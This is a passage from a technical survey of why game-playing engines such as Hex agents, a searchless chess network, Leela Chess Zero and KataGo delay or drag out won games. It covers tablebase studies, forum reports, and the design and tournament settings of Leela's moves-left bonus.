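A delaying move makes the game longer but leaves the position won, unlike a delay that loses the win. Match results don't show these moves, so researchers have to look for them in individual positions. A study of Hex did this directly, and studies of chess provide more indirect evidence.

### Wasted moves in Hex

Lovering and colleagues took their Hex agents from Andy Jones, who had trained them for a 2021 study of how playing strength depends on board size and computing power. The main results come from Jones's strongest agent, whose network has eight layers of 512 neurons each. The agent plays on a 9 × 9 board and searches 64 nodes per move, compared with the 800 simulations per move AlphaZero used in training.

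The researchers compared Jones's agent with MoHex, an older program that combines tree search with pattern matching and a method for detecting connections. MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones's agent won about 92% of its games against MoHex when it played Black, the side that moves first and wins with perfect play. MoHex finishes its games quickly, but only because its programmers hard-coded it to connect the winning chain, a rule that Jones's agent lacks.

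In one position, which the researchers worked out by hand, Black can win at once by filling cell B. Black can also fill cell A, which forms a "bridge" with cells B and C. If White then fills B or C, Black fills the other and wins a round later. The researchers ran the agent's search 100 times from this position, and most runs gave the slower move A a higher probability than the immediate win. The value after B was 1, but the value after A was also high.

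Small differences in value have little influence on a search of 64 nodes. With Leela's default constant, a move with a prior of 0.05 would need a lead in Q of about 0.15 to get as many visits as a move with a prior of 0.40. A lead that large is impossible when both moves have values near 1. Jones's agent has its own settings, so the 0.15 figure is only a rough guide.

A second position comes from one of the agent's own games. Black has three bridges, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge. Filling one cell of each bridge completes the chain, so Black needs three more moves and can choose from six useful cells. The agent sometimes filled a seventh cell that did almost nothing. It played against itself from this position 100 times and took more moves than necessary in 49 of the games.

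The moves in this position had nearly equal values. The paper's text gives every move a value above 0.99, while its figure caption gives most of them values above 0.98. Again with 64 simulations and Leela's constant, a Q lead of 0.02 would offset a prior difference of only about 0.05, so the priors could easily determine which move is chosen.

The count of 49 has a standard error of about five games. It comes from a single position that the researchers chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the agent delays in general.

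A broader test used dead cells, which can't affect the result, and captured cells. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because if the opponent fills it, the owner has a reply that makes the move worthless. Neither player should ever fill either kind. The researchers generated 100 boards for each kind of cell, repeated this with three random seeds, and had the agent play each board out against itself. It failed a test if it ever filled one of those cells, and at the end of training it still failed about 25% of the tests.

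That figure is the share of games with at least one wasted move, not the share of moves wasted. The agent also played both sides, and a losing player has as little reason as a winning one to avoid a useless cell, so some of the failures may be pointless moves in lost positions.

In other cases, the agent may have filled cells without recognising that they were useless. Lovering and colleagues trained "probes", simple classifiers that try to detect a pattern on the board from the network's internal activity. The probes detected dead and captured cells less reliably than most other patterns. The researchers leave open whether ignorance or indifference caused the failures.

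The agent got better at avoiding these cells during training. This is compatible with indifference to how quickly a win comes, because a wasted move can change who wins while the game is still close.

### Why the Hex tests allow only one winning move

An agent that leaves a winning bridge unfinished may not recognise the pattern, or it may be delaying the win. Lovering and colleagues therefore tested their agent in positions where waiting loses. For each of seven useful patterns, they placed the pattern at a random spot on the board and connected it to Black's edges. They gave White a chain that was complete except for a gap at the pattern, and added a few random pieces to make the position legal. In the bridge test, White fills one cell of the bridge, and Black has to fill the other at once. If Black plays anywhere else, White closes the gap and wins. By the end of training, the agent could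 use all seven patterns to win such games.

The researchers also ran the tests without connecting White's chain. The agent then had time to win in other ways and could put off the expected move without losing. It sometimes did so, and played the expected move less often than in the forced tests. The researchers varied other features of the boards, but only White's connection made a significant difference. The agent had used the patterns in the forced tests, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lower scores.

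In the forced positions, White is always about to complete a chain, so an agent could pass by blocking that chain without understanding the pattern. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but point out that pass rates differ somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the pattern matters. They also suggest that AlphaGo's slack moves in won games may have the same cause as the wasted moves in Hex.

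### A chess network that changes plans

The chess program of Ruoss and colleagues plays without search. Its network predicts a win percentage for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. The training positions came from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, producing about 15.3 billion labels. The largest network has 270 million parameters.

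Stockfish normally gives its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of x centipawns to a win percentage with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·x))

Every forced mate got 100%, whatever its length. Typical evaluations therefore fall into the 128 bins as follows:

| Stockfish's evaluation | Win percentage | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pawns ahead | 75.1% | 97 |
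| 10 pawns ahead | 97.5% | 125 |
| 15 pawns ahead | 99.6% | 128 |
| Mate in 5 | 100% | 128 |
| Mate in 3 | 100% | 128 |

The top bin starts at an advantage of about 13 pawns. Below that, a larger advantage gets a higher percentage, so the labels still reward progress. Inside the top bin, the network's target is practically the same for every move.

The researchers also trained networks to copy Stockfish's best move instead of predicting values. When several moves tied for the highest win percentage, the researchers arbitrarily labeled one as best. In a position with several forced mates, the move labeled best could therefore lead to any of them, including the slowest.

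The paper gives an example of this from a game between its smallest network, with 9 million parameters, and a human with a Lichess blitz rating of 2145. The network, playing White, could have forced mate in 3 with a knight check on h6. It gave check with the knight on d6 instead, which left it with a mate in 5.

Choosing the mate in 5 would have delayed the win by only two moves if the program had followed it through. But the program evaluates every position afresh, with no memory of its earlier moves. When all the winning moves have nearly the same prediction, small errors in the network's output determine which one it plays, and these errors change from one position to the next. The program may start a mating attack with its knight, switch to pushing a pawn, and then bring the knight back, without finishing any of the winning plans these moves belong to. Leela's choice between tied moves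 depends mainly on its priors, whereas this program has neither priors nor a search tree to carry over from the previous move.

Ruoss and colleagues write that the program sometimes failed to take a virtually guaranteed win, and that it could end up drawing or losing as small risks added up. They don't report how many wins it lost this way.

The program uses a workaround for games on Lichess. When the network rates all of its top five moves above 99%, the program checks with Stockfish that they are winning and, if so, plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish scores shorter mates above longer ones, which adds the preference for speed that the labels lack. Using the same ranking on every move also keeps the program to one plan. The check doesn't cover positions with only two, three or four clearly winning moves, where the program can also switch between plans.

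Slow finishing may also have affected the program's ratings. The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers hypothesize that humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs make their opponent play on to mate. They also hypothesize that ratings from the two groups of players aren't comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They didn't test which of these explains the gap.

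All of this indifference comes from the labels, which, unlike AlphaZero's, aren't based on self-play results. If AlphaZero often fails to finish wins from a kind of position, the average label for those positions falls, but here a forced mate is labeled 100% even if the network is likely to fail to carry it out. The experiment therefore shows how a player behaves when its winning moves have equal values, but not that training on self-play results makes those values equal.

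### Leela against endgame tablebases

A tablebase shows whether an engine's move keeps a win, and one that stores distance to mate also shows whether the move brings mate nearer. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on every unique legal position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, except those where all moves lead to the same result. They used the Gaviota tablebases, which store distance to mate.

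The main tests compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training. Each network played both on its own, by choosing the move with the highest prior, and with a search of 400 simulations. The researchers turned off the rule that lets Leela abandon less promising moves early, so that the search would behave more like AlphaZero's. The strong network made the following numbers of mistakes:

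| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against bare king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Across all six four-piece endgames, the strong network with search made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or roughly one in 29,000.

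Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if, under perfect play, it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They count any other move as correct, even if it takes the engine further from mate. The table therefore measures how often a single move by Leela gives away a result, not how quickly Leela wins.

The ending with a rook against a bare king shows how much this test leaves out. With best play, White can mate in at most 16 moves from any winning position. Choosing at random among the moves that keep the win would mostly mean avoiding stalemate and the loss of the rook. A program that did this would get a perfect score but could easily fail to mate within fifty moves. Leela's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it would mate within 16 moves or shuffle its pieces until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule.

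The researchers leave for future work how often the engine keeps the win but increases the distance to mate, and how often it would then run into the fifty-move rule. Their data would be a natural starting point, since the tablebase already contains the distance before and after each move. But they would have to play games out to answer the second question, because each test covers only one move.

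In the queen against rook ending, the engine with 400 simulations made mistakes only in positions with a high "decision depth", which for a winning position is the number of plies to mate. At shallow depths, search corrected all of the network's mistakes. A delaying move that takes the engine further from mate can therefore lead from positions it plays perfectly to positions where it sometimes fails. Among the deeper positions, however, the error rate doesn't rise steadily with depth.

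The error rates also give a rough estimate of the implicit discount, the small penalty that self-play mistakes put on slow wins. With 400 simulations, the engine gave away about 0.0014% of wins in queen against rook and 0.010% in pawn against pawn. If it made mistakes at these rates on every move, taking 50 extra moves would lower the expected result by about 0.0007 in the first ending and 0.005 in the second, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0. With 1,600 simulations, it gave away no wins in queen against rook, so its mistakes would put no penalty on delay there.

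These results indicate how weak the incentive to finish quickly can become once an engine has learned an ending well. They are not estimates for real training games, because the tests count every legal position once, however rarely it occurs in play, and self-play adds random noise to the engine's choices.

Haque and colleagues also traced several mistakes through the search. In one position, White has three king moves, of which two win and one draws. The value head gave the drawing move 0.914 and the higher-rated winning move 0.850, and the drawing move also had the highest prior. The search began to choose a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. The engine lost the win without first delaying it, because it overrated a drawn position. A preference for shorter wins would not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

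Haque's master's thesis extends the study to samples from a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two engines on endgames with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish's. A search of up to 400 nodes greatly reduced the number of mistakes both engines made in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it.

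Their comparison uses the same definition of a mistake, so it doesn't show which engine wins faster either. One analysis covered winning positions in which White attacks Black's last pawn. Human players usually take such a pawn at once, because that leaves Black with a bare king. Leela made relatively few of its mistakes in these positions. But leaving the pawn alone also counts as correct if the position stays won, so the figures don't show how often Leela took it.

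Sadmine and colleagues also set the fifty-move count to zero in every test position, so the engine always had the maximum time to make progress, and the tests couldn't show whether its play changes as the limit approaches.

### Users' reports of Leela's endgame play

Leela's users have described its endgame play improving as the fifty-move limit approached. In the 2020 forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, OliverBr, the author of the chess engine OliThink, wrote that Leela 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame on his computer but then gave away pieces for nothing in won endings. He said it played well and won only when the fifty-move rule threatened. In the thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user similarly reported that Leela moved its pieces around for a while and began to convert its endgames just before the fifty-move draw.

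The draw rule can explain the late change, since delaying moves lose value only once the search finds lines that reach the limit. The sacrifices need a further explanation, because a tie in value doesn't favour giving up a piece over playing a quiet move. A tablebase may explain them. Suppose the network values a winning middlegame at 0.98, and White can give up a piece to reach a won position in the tablebase. The search can assign that position a value of exactly 1, so the sacrifice scores higher than keeping the piece, even if the win then takes longer. The opponent's capture also restarts the fifty-move count, which leaves more time for delay.

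One participant in OliverBr's thread recalled that Komodo MCTS, a version of another chess engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search, also dragged out its endgames, and said that Komodo's developers blamed the combination of tree search and Syzygy tablebases. This second-hand account suggests that the problem may occur even without a network trained by self-play. Another participant, MOBMAT, expected the delay to be less noticeable with tablebases that give true distances to mate.

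Some users have interpreted odd moves as deliberate. SmurfOnSteroids, in *Theory*, discussed a game against the engine Chiron in which Leela sacrificed queens and promoted pawns to a rook and a knight instead of queens. He suggested that these moves simplified the position and meant Leela didn't have to check for stalemate. A queen controls more squares than a rook, so it can cause stalemate more easily. If Leela had lost wins this way in training, its value head could have learned to rate the rook slightly higher. But if both promotions win with near certainty, their values are almost equal, and a small difference in the priors could produce the same move. The game alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

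A change in training may even have reduced the penalty for delay. Eric Bonneau, who posts as Tibono, explained in the thread on endgame training that, as far as he understood, one series of Leela networks used tablebase results instead of the game's own result once a position had five pieces or fewer. This corrects the label when the engine spoils a won ending by mistake. But the ending can also still be labeled +1 when the engine shuffles until the fifty-move rule ends the game, so the network no longer learns from that game that shuffling can throw away a win.

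All these reports concern wasted moves. In *Endgame analysis*, a thread on another forum, a user makes the more serious claim that networks from Leela's T60 series could throw away a win when they had many ways to win. The user recommends an older network or Stockfish for analysing endgames. The post gives no positions, so readers can't check whether Leela wasted moves before losing the win or misjudged a position, as in the king-move example from the tablebase study.

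People are also more likely to post a game in which an engine gives away its queen than one in which it mates in twelve moves. The reports therefore show that long delays happened with some versions of Leela, but not how common they were. Most reports lack details such as the search time and the tablebase settings, which affect how Leela chooses between winning moves. In the last thread, a user replied that version 0.25 had introduced a moves-left head, which they expected to improve Leela's endgames after enough training.

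## Predicting the remaining game length in Leela Chess Zero

A won game gets the same value label whether it lasts five more plies or fifty-nine. Leela's developers kept that label and added a second, the number of plies left in the game, which the moves-left head learns to predict. The search uses this prediction to give a small bonus to moves that shorten a won game or prolong a lost one.

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for the head on 2 May 2020 and listed four possible uses:

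- The search could take a shorter route to a win, which the developers hoped would reduce "shuffling".
- Self-play could do the same, so that networks would learn to avoid shuffling even in an engine that doesn't use the head in its search.
- The engine could manage its thinking time better.
- Users could see how long the engine expects the game to last.

The next version added the display and can report the prediction in full moves. Leela has also gained several new ways of managing its clock, but the release notes don't connect any of them with the head. The bonus for shorter wins has been developed the most.

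### What the head learns to predict

Haque and colleagues describe the moves-left target as the number of plies remaining in the game. In a game that ends in mate on ply 81, the label is 81 in the opening position, 80 after White's first move, and 1 just before mate. The program can calculate all these labels once the game is over. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, a collection of the project's release notes, version 0.25 introduced a training data format that passes them to the network.

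Similar positions lead to games of different lengths, so the head has to predict one length for all of them. That prediction depends on the training loss, which the release notes don't specify. The best prediction is the mean length under a squared error and the median under an absolute error. If nine out of ten games end after 10 more plies and the tenth lasts 110, the mean is 20 and the median is 10. The Huber loss, a common compromise, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its best prediction usually falls between the mean and the median.

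With any of these losses, the head predicts the remaining length of the engine's self-play games, which can be much longer than the distance to mate if the engine tends to delay wins.

Suppose White has two winning moves. After move A, White can mate within 5 more plies, but only by following up correctly. If it doesn't, the game lasts another 60 plies. After move B, the game always lasts another 60. The mean length after move A then depends on how often the engine follows up correctly in its training games:

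| Games with the correct follow-up | Mean length after A | Plies saved compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 |
| 5% | 57.25 | 2.75 |
| 30% | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 55 |

If the engine never carries out the mate, its moves-left head won't learn to predict a shorter game after move A. If it carries out the mate in some games, the mean game length after move A falls, and a bonus for shorter games can then make the mate more common in the next round of training. A head that learned the median would predict 60 plies for both moves until the engine carried out the mate in at least half the games.

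The predicted length also depends on who wins. If W, D and L are the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and t stands for the average remaining length of games with each result, then the mean is

E[plies] = W · t_win + D · t_draw + L · t_loss

Suppose White wins 90% of games from a position, after 40 plies on average, and draws the other 10% after 150 plies of shuffling. The mean remaining length is 51 plies. A move that removes the risk of a draw lowers the mean to 40, so it looks 11 plies faster even though it doesn't speed up the win. If the draws came from perpetual check after 10 plies, the mean would be 37, and a move that raised the risk of a draw from 10% to 15% would look faster, with a mean of 35.5, even though it is worse.

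Training games that stop before mate are another source of error. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), the user yurikvelo distinguished the distance to mate from the distance to adjudication, which ends a game once one side is far enough ahead. If self-play games end by adjudication or resignation, the labels omit the plies that remained until mate. A position just before resignation then has a moves-left label of 1, even if mate is 40 plies away.

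### How the search uses the prediction

During the search, Leela adds the moves-left bonus to the PUCT score of each move:

S(a) = Q(a) + U(a) + B(a)

Here Q(a) is the move's average value, U(a) is the part of the score that depends on the move's prior and visits, and B(a) is the new bonus. Version 0.25 already shows this total for each move in its detailed output. The bonus is a separate term, so the value head's target stays the same.

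Leela Chess Zero's documentation lists six options for the bonus, and their descriptions amount to the following formula:

B(a) = min(k · Δ, cap) · (f₀ + f₁ · |Q| + f₂ · Q²)

Δ is the predicted number of plies that the move saves if the side making it is winning, or adds if that side is losing. The slope, k, converts plies into units of value, and the cap limits the result. The bonus applies only if the absolute value of Q, the value of the position before the move, is above a threshold.

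| Option | Default | Role |
|---|---|---|
| MovesLeftThreshold | 0.80 | Value that \|Q\| has to exceed |
| MovesLeftSlope | 0.00 | k, the bonus per ply |
| MovesLeftMaxEffect | 0.03 | The cap |
| MovesLeftConstantFactor | 0.00 | f₀ |
| MovesLeftScaledFactor | 1.65 | f₁ |
| MovesLeftQuadraticFactor | −0.65 | f₂ |

A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to an expected score of 90%, with a draw counted as half a point. The bonus applies when the expected score is above 90% or below 10%, and between those scores the engine plays as if it had no moves-left head. When the engine is losing, the bonus favors the move that delays the loss longest, even if every move has a value of −1.

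The default slope can't be exactly zero, because the bonus would then always be zero. The documentation rounds every number to two decimal places, so any slope below 0.005 appears as 0.00. Leela's settings for recent seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a computer tournament, include a slope of 0.0027, which would also appear as 0.00. With that slope, the bonus reaches a cap of 0.03 when a move saves about 11 plies, and saving more plies doesn't increase it.

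The three factors make the bonus grow with the size of the advantage. A certain win gets the full bonus, since 1.65 − 0.65 = 1. The negative quadratic factor makes the bonus grow quickly at first and more slowly as |Q| approaches 1. At |Q| = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.66, compared with 0.5 if the bonus grew in proportion to |Q|.

### A smooth start above the threshold

If Leela put Q directly into the formula, the bonus would jump at the threshold. The multiplier is 0.90 at |Q| = 0.80, so a change in the evaluation from 0.799 to 0.801 would switch on nine tenths of the full effect. According to Ecosyste.ms, version 0.30 changed the threshold's effect "to create a smooth transition".

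The notes don't give the new formula. The simplest way to get a smooth start is to rescale the part of |Q| above the threshold so that it runs from 0 to 1:

q = (|Q| − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80)

and then to use q in place of |Q| in the multiplier. The two versions differ most just above the threshold:

| \|Q\| | Multiplier without rescaling | Multiplier with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
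| 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a position with Q = 0.95, a move that saves 12 plies has a slope term of 0.0027 × 12 = 0.0324, which the cap reduces to 0.03. With rescaling, q is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.65 × 0.75 − 0.65 × 0.75² = 0.872, so the bonus is about 0.026. Without rescaling, it would be about 0.029. The printed cap may be rounded, and if the actual cap is above 0.0324, the bonus with rescaling is 0.028.

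### Whether the bonus can overcome the prior

In the earlier example of a slow win with a prior of 0.40 and a fast one with a prior of 0.05, the fast move needed a lead of 0.043 to get as many visits as the slow one within 800 simulations, so a bonus of 0.026 isn't enough. If the slow move leaves the predicted length unchanged and both moves have the same Q, the fast move's visits rise from 88 to about 250 and the slow move's fall from 712 to about 550, so Leela still plays the slow move.

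A longer search changes this result because the influence of the priors shrinks as the number of simulations grows, while the bonus stays the same. The fast move catches up after about 2,200 simulations and then pulls ahead. For a move that shortens the game by only two plies, the bonus at Q = 0.95 is about 0.005, and the same difference in priors would outweigh it for about 68,000 simulations.

The bonus can also offset errors in the value head that a longer search alone doesn't correct. If the network overrates the slow move by 0.01, a bonus of 0.026 for the fast move more than offsets the error.

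The search can't give a bonus to a move it has never visited, because the network first has to evaluate the resulting position. A mating move with a very low prior can therefore still go unnoticed.

The second use on the developers' list would help with this, because if self-play included the bonus, the fast move's prior would rise with every round of training. Suppose that in the example the policy head copies the visit shares exactly and the predicted lengths don't change. The fast move would then get 31% of the visits to the two winning moves after the first round, 42% after the second and 52% after the third. From then on, the engine would choose the fast move even in a search of 800 simulations.

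A bonus too small to reverse the preference for the slow move in one search can thus reverse it over several rounds if the bonus is consistent. The release notes don't report whether Leela's self-play used the bonus, or whether its networks learned to shuffle less.

### Better length estimates inside the tree

Two changes in version 0.26 show that the search refines the head's predictions, much as it refines a move's value by averaging over the positions below it. In the first, when the search proves a position's result, Leela now updates the positions above it as if the result had been known from the start. According to Ecosyste.ms, this makes the length estimates converge faster.

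The other change reduces how much the losing side's blunders distort the average remaining game length. Suppose Black can hold out for 40 plies with one reply but allows mate on the next ply with another. If 10 of 100 visits go to the blunder, the average is 36.1 plies instead of 40, although Black would never choose the blunder. Version 0.26 removes a move's prior once the search knows the move leads to immediate defeat, unless the alternatives are equally bad. The move then gets fewer visits.

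The search can thus correct some length predictions that reflect slow self-play. If self-play games usually lasted another 60 plies from a position, but the search tree contains a mate after 5, visits to that mate lower the estimate. This works only when the search reaches the mate, so the raw prediction matters most when the end of the game is still far away.

Leela handles proven mates with a separate rule that doesn't depend on the head. Since version 0.25, it has preferred a shorter mate to a longer one when the search has proved both. The two mates still have equal values, but visit counts no longer decide between them. An earlier version had already made Leela play a checkmate whenever it saw one on the next move. Before that, according to the notes, it could choose another good move instead.

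These rules cover only mates short enough for the search to prove. For longer wins, only the moves-left head makes the engine prefer a faster win, unless the position has few enough pieces for a tablebase.

### What the engine gives up for a faster win

Besides breaking ties, the bonus can make the engine choose a move with a slightly lower expected result. At the assumed slope, one full move, or two plies, is worth 0.0054 when the win is nearly certain. That value would be right if every extra move carried a risk of about 1 in 185 of turning the win into a draw.

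Leela's measured error rates are much lower, at least in simple endings. Judged by the error rates that Haque and colleagues found with 400 simulations, the bonus penalizes an extra move roughly 400 times too heavily in queen against rook and about 50 times too heavily in pawn against pawn. It therefore favors short games more than the risk of a mistake would explain.

This preference can make the engine choose a riskier win. In the earlier example, a risky mate in 3 is worth 0.970 and a safer 30-move plan is worth 0.985. The bonus can add almost 0.03 to the quick mate, which is enough to make the engine choose it. The engine would then win sooner but draw about three games in a hundred instead of one or two.

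With the default settings, the cap prevents a single bonus from offsetting a loss of value greater than 0.03. If moves that lengthen the game also receive a penalty of up to 0.03, the bonus and penalty together can offset a loss of at most 0.06. Throwing away a clear win usually lowers the value by far more than that, once the search has recognised the mistake.

The threshold prevents a more serious problem in balanced games, where the shortest way to finish may be a draw. Suppose White has a small advantage with Q = 0.30 and the network expects 80 more plies. One move keeps both numbers unchanged, while another leads to exchanges that lower Q to 0.28 and the expected length to 60 plies. With the threshold at zero and a slope of 0.007, as in one of Leela's early tournament configurations, the second move would get a bonus of 0.007 × 20 × 0.30 = 0.042, which is more than the 0.02 drop in Q.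 White would give up part of its advantage for a shorter game, even if the game became shorter mainly because a draw was more likely.

In the 2021 thread *Lc0 Game Length*, yurikvelo suspected that the head biases Leela towards exchanges and simpler positions, though he said he didn't know exactly how it worked. His suspicion was reasonable for a threshold of zero, but with a threshold of 0.80, the bias can appear only when one side is already close to winning.

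### From an inactive option to a default setting

Leela first shipped with the bonus inactive. The network packaged with some builds of version 0.26 included a moves-left head, but the default threshold was 1.0. Since |Q| can't exceed 1, the bonus never applied unless the user lowered the threshold. Users could also switch the head off completely. According to the release notes, this might make the engine a tiny bit faster, so predicting the length of the game takes very little computing time.

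Version 0.28, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 26 August 2021, changed the default moves-left settings. The notes don't list the new values, but the default threshold was 0 just before version 0.30, so the bonus had become active by then. Version 0.30 raised the threshold to 0.8 and introduced the smooth transition.

The developers used the bonus in tournaments well before it became a default. Leela Chess Zero's record of its TCEC settings shows how much they varied it. The last column gives the bonus for a move that saves 12 plies, before the multiplier for Q:

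| TCEC season | Threshold | Slope | Cap | Bonus for 12 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, final | 0 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.084 |
| 19, top division | 0.863 | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 19, final | 0 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| 21, top division | not listed | 0.0088 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 21, final | not listed | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 24 to 26, finals | 0.8 | 0.0027 | not listed | about 0.03 |

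Between the top division and the final of Season 19, the team raised the slope tenfold and removed the threshold. In Season 21, it instead weakened the effect for the final by cutting the cap from 0.1 to 0.02. The last row assumes the current default cap. The settings for Seasons 22 and 23 don't include the moves-left options, so the team may have used the defaults.

The early configurations had caps high enough to influence many moves. With a slope of 0.004 and a cap of 0.2, the bonus kept growing until a move saved 50 plies. Since the Season 21 final, the bonus has reached its cap after 10 or 11 plies, so very large predicted savings carry much less weight. A network's prediction that a move will shorten the game by 50 plies is probably less reliable than its prediction that one win is somewhat quicker than another, and a low cap limits the damage if the larger prediction is wrong.

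Version 0.30 also introduced a new form of contempt, a setting that makes the engine play as if it were stronger than its opponent. Leela adjusts its win, draw and loss probabilities to reflect a difference in Elo rating. The developers' post *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* recommends a moves-left threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for more extreme contempt settings.

The likely reason is that contempt raises Q without changing the position. Against a much weaker opponent, a small advantage may already give an expected score of 90%. The engine still has to outplay the opponent to win, and long, complicated games give it more chances to do so. With the default threshold, it could shorten the game too early. A threshold of 0.95 delays the bonus until the expected score, including contempt, exceeds 97.5%.

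The moves-left head is still part of Leela. The current documentation lists all six options for the bonus, and the developers' introduction to AlphaZero mentions the head as an addition to the original design. The notes for version 0.31 and version 0.32, released in August 2025, don't mention any changes to it. Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*, reposted a message in which the developers said they were considering more network heads and a new training data format after the next release. The message doesn't specify what those heads would predict.

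### Effects on game length and playing strength

Brian Richardson wrote in *Lc0 Game Length* that the head didn't appear to add playing strength but tended to reduce the "trolling", or delaying of wins, for which Leela was known in endgames. He gave no measurements.

The bonus could plausibly work as intended without making the engine stronger, because winning sooner improves a match result only if the longer game would have ended in a draw or loss. Tablebases further reduce the possible gain, since they already prevent many endgame mistakes. The engine may also lose a few points when the bonus leads it to choose a quicker but riskier move.

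The most detailed match results come from a test by Mattblachess, which Lothar reposted on a German computer chess forum. Several versions of Leela each played 100 rapid games against Stockfish 11. Both engines had 15 minutes per game plus 5 seconds per move, and both could use tablebases for positions with up to six pieces. Five of the Leela versions used a moves-left head, and an older one didn't:

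| Leela version and network | Moves-left head | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25.1, 63677 | yes | 15 | 79 | 6 | 54.5 |
| 0.25.1, sv-4175 | yes | 17 | 75 | 8 | 54.5 |
| 0.25.1, sv-4082 | yes | 20 | 69 | 11 | 54.5 |
| 0.25.1, jio-3972 | yes | 11 | 80 | 9 | 51.0 |
| 0.25.1, 63730 | yes | 12 | 77 | 11 | 50.5 |
| 0.24, t60-3010 | no | 9 | 79 | 12 | 48.5 |

The versions with the head averaged 53.0 points, 4.5 more than the version without it, or about 31 Elo. But the standard error of the difference, calculated from the wins, draws and losses, is about 2.5 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. The networks also differ in other ways, and a newer network may be stronger for reasons unrelated to the length of its games.

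Networks 63677 and 63730 in the table both ran in version 0.25.1 with settings that the tester labelled "MLH2", yet they scored 54.5 and 50.5. Their results differ by almost as much as the supposed effect of the head, so a difference of this size proves little.

For one of the other networks, sv-4175, the post lists a moves-left threshold of 0.5, a slope of 0.007 and a cap of 0.1. With these settings, a move that saved 12 plies would have received a bonus of 0.084 before the multiplier, nearly three times the current maximum. The test can't show whether the weaker default bonus has the same effect. The post also doesn't report how many moves the games took, which the head was meant to change.

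Leela's TCEC results don't isolate the effect either. It beat Stockfish 52.5 to 47.5 in the Season 17 final, before the head existed, and lost 46.5 to 53.5 in the next final, with the bonus switched on. Stockfish, Leela's network and the hardware also changed between the two matches. Leela's score in later finals rose and fell along with similar changes on both sides.

The tablebase study by Haque and colleagues probably measured Leela without the moves-left bonus. They used version 0.27 and left almost all settings at their defaults. The release notes for that version don't mention moves-left settings, so the bonus's threshold was probably still 1.0, as in version 0.26. Even if the bonus had been active, its effect would have been unlikely to show, because the test doesn't measure how quickly Leela wins.

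A direct test would have the same network play out the same won positions with and without the bonus, using the same number of simulations. The number of plies to mate would show whether the bonus shortens wins, and the number of spoiled wins would show whether it makes Leela spoil more of them. In endings with few enough pieces, the Gaviota tablebases could also show whether each move brings mate nearer. This would help distinguish wins that are shorter because Leela plays better moves from those that are shorter because its opponent defends badly.

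## Rewarding a larger margin in KataGo

Go engines that learn only from wins and losses also value all wins equally, but in Go this affects the winning margin. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and at the end each gets a point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. White gets a bonus called komi for moving second, usually 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. A win by 0.5 points and a win by 20.5 both get the label +1, so an engine that is certain to win by 20.5 can give away 20 points without lowering its value estimate.

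Go players call a move that gives up points a slack move. Commentators noticed such moves in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Some of AlphaGo's games against itself ended in half-point wins. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a Go engine that can aim for a higher score, attributes AlphaGo's slack moves to its win/loss reward. It cites moves 210 and 214 of a game in *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's book on AlphaGo.

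Some players defended these moves as a deliberate trade of points for safety. In Gomoto's forum thread *Score mean versus probability*, Bill Spight objected that nobody had proved this. He argued that an engine calculates its win rate as if it were playing itself, so the win rate doesn't reflect a blind spot that only a different opponent would exploit. In one position, the engine ELF recommended a move worth a third of a point over a larger move that would have settled the game. ELF would have won either way, and Spight knew of no game that a top engine had lost to human play by giving up a few points in the endgame.

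### Predicting the score

KataGo, an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero, predicts the score as well as the winner. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) added outputs for the final score difference and for the owner of each intersection. The score output gives a probability for each of 842 possible differences, from −420.5 to +420.5.

Two terms in the training loss compare this distribution with the actual score. The first depends only on the probability the network gave to the exact result. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so it also measures how far off the prediction was. If a game ends at +5.5, the sum in the second term is 1 if the network put all its probability on +6.5, and 10 if it put it all on +15.5. The network also learns to output the distribution's mean and standard deviation, both of which the search uses.

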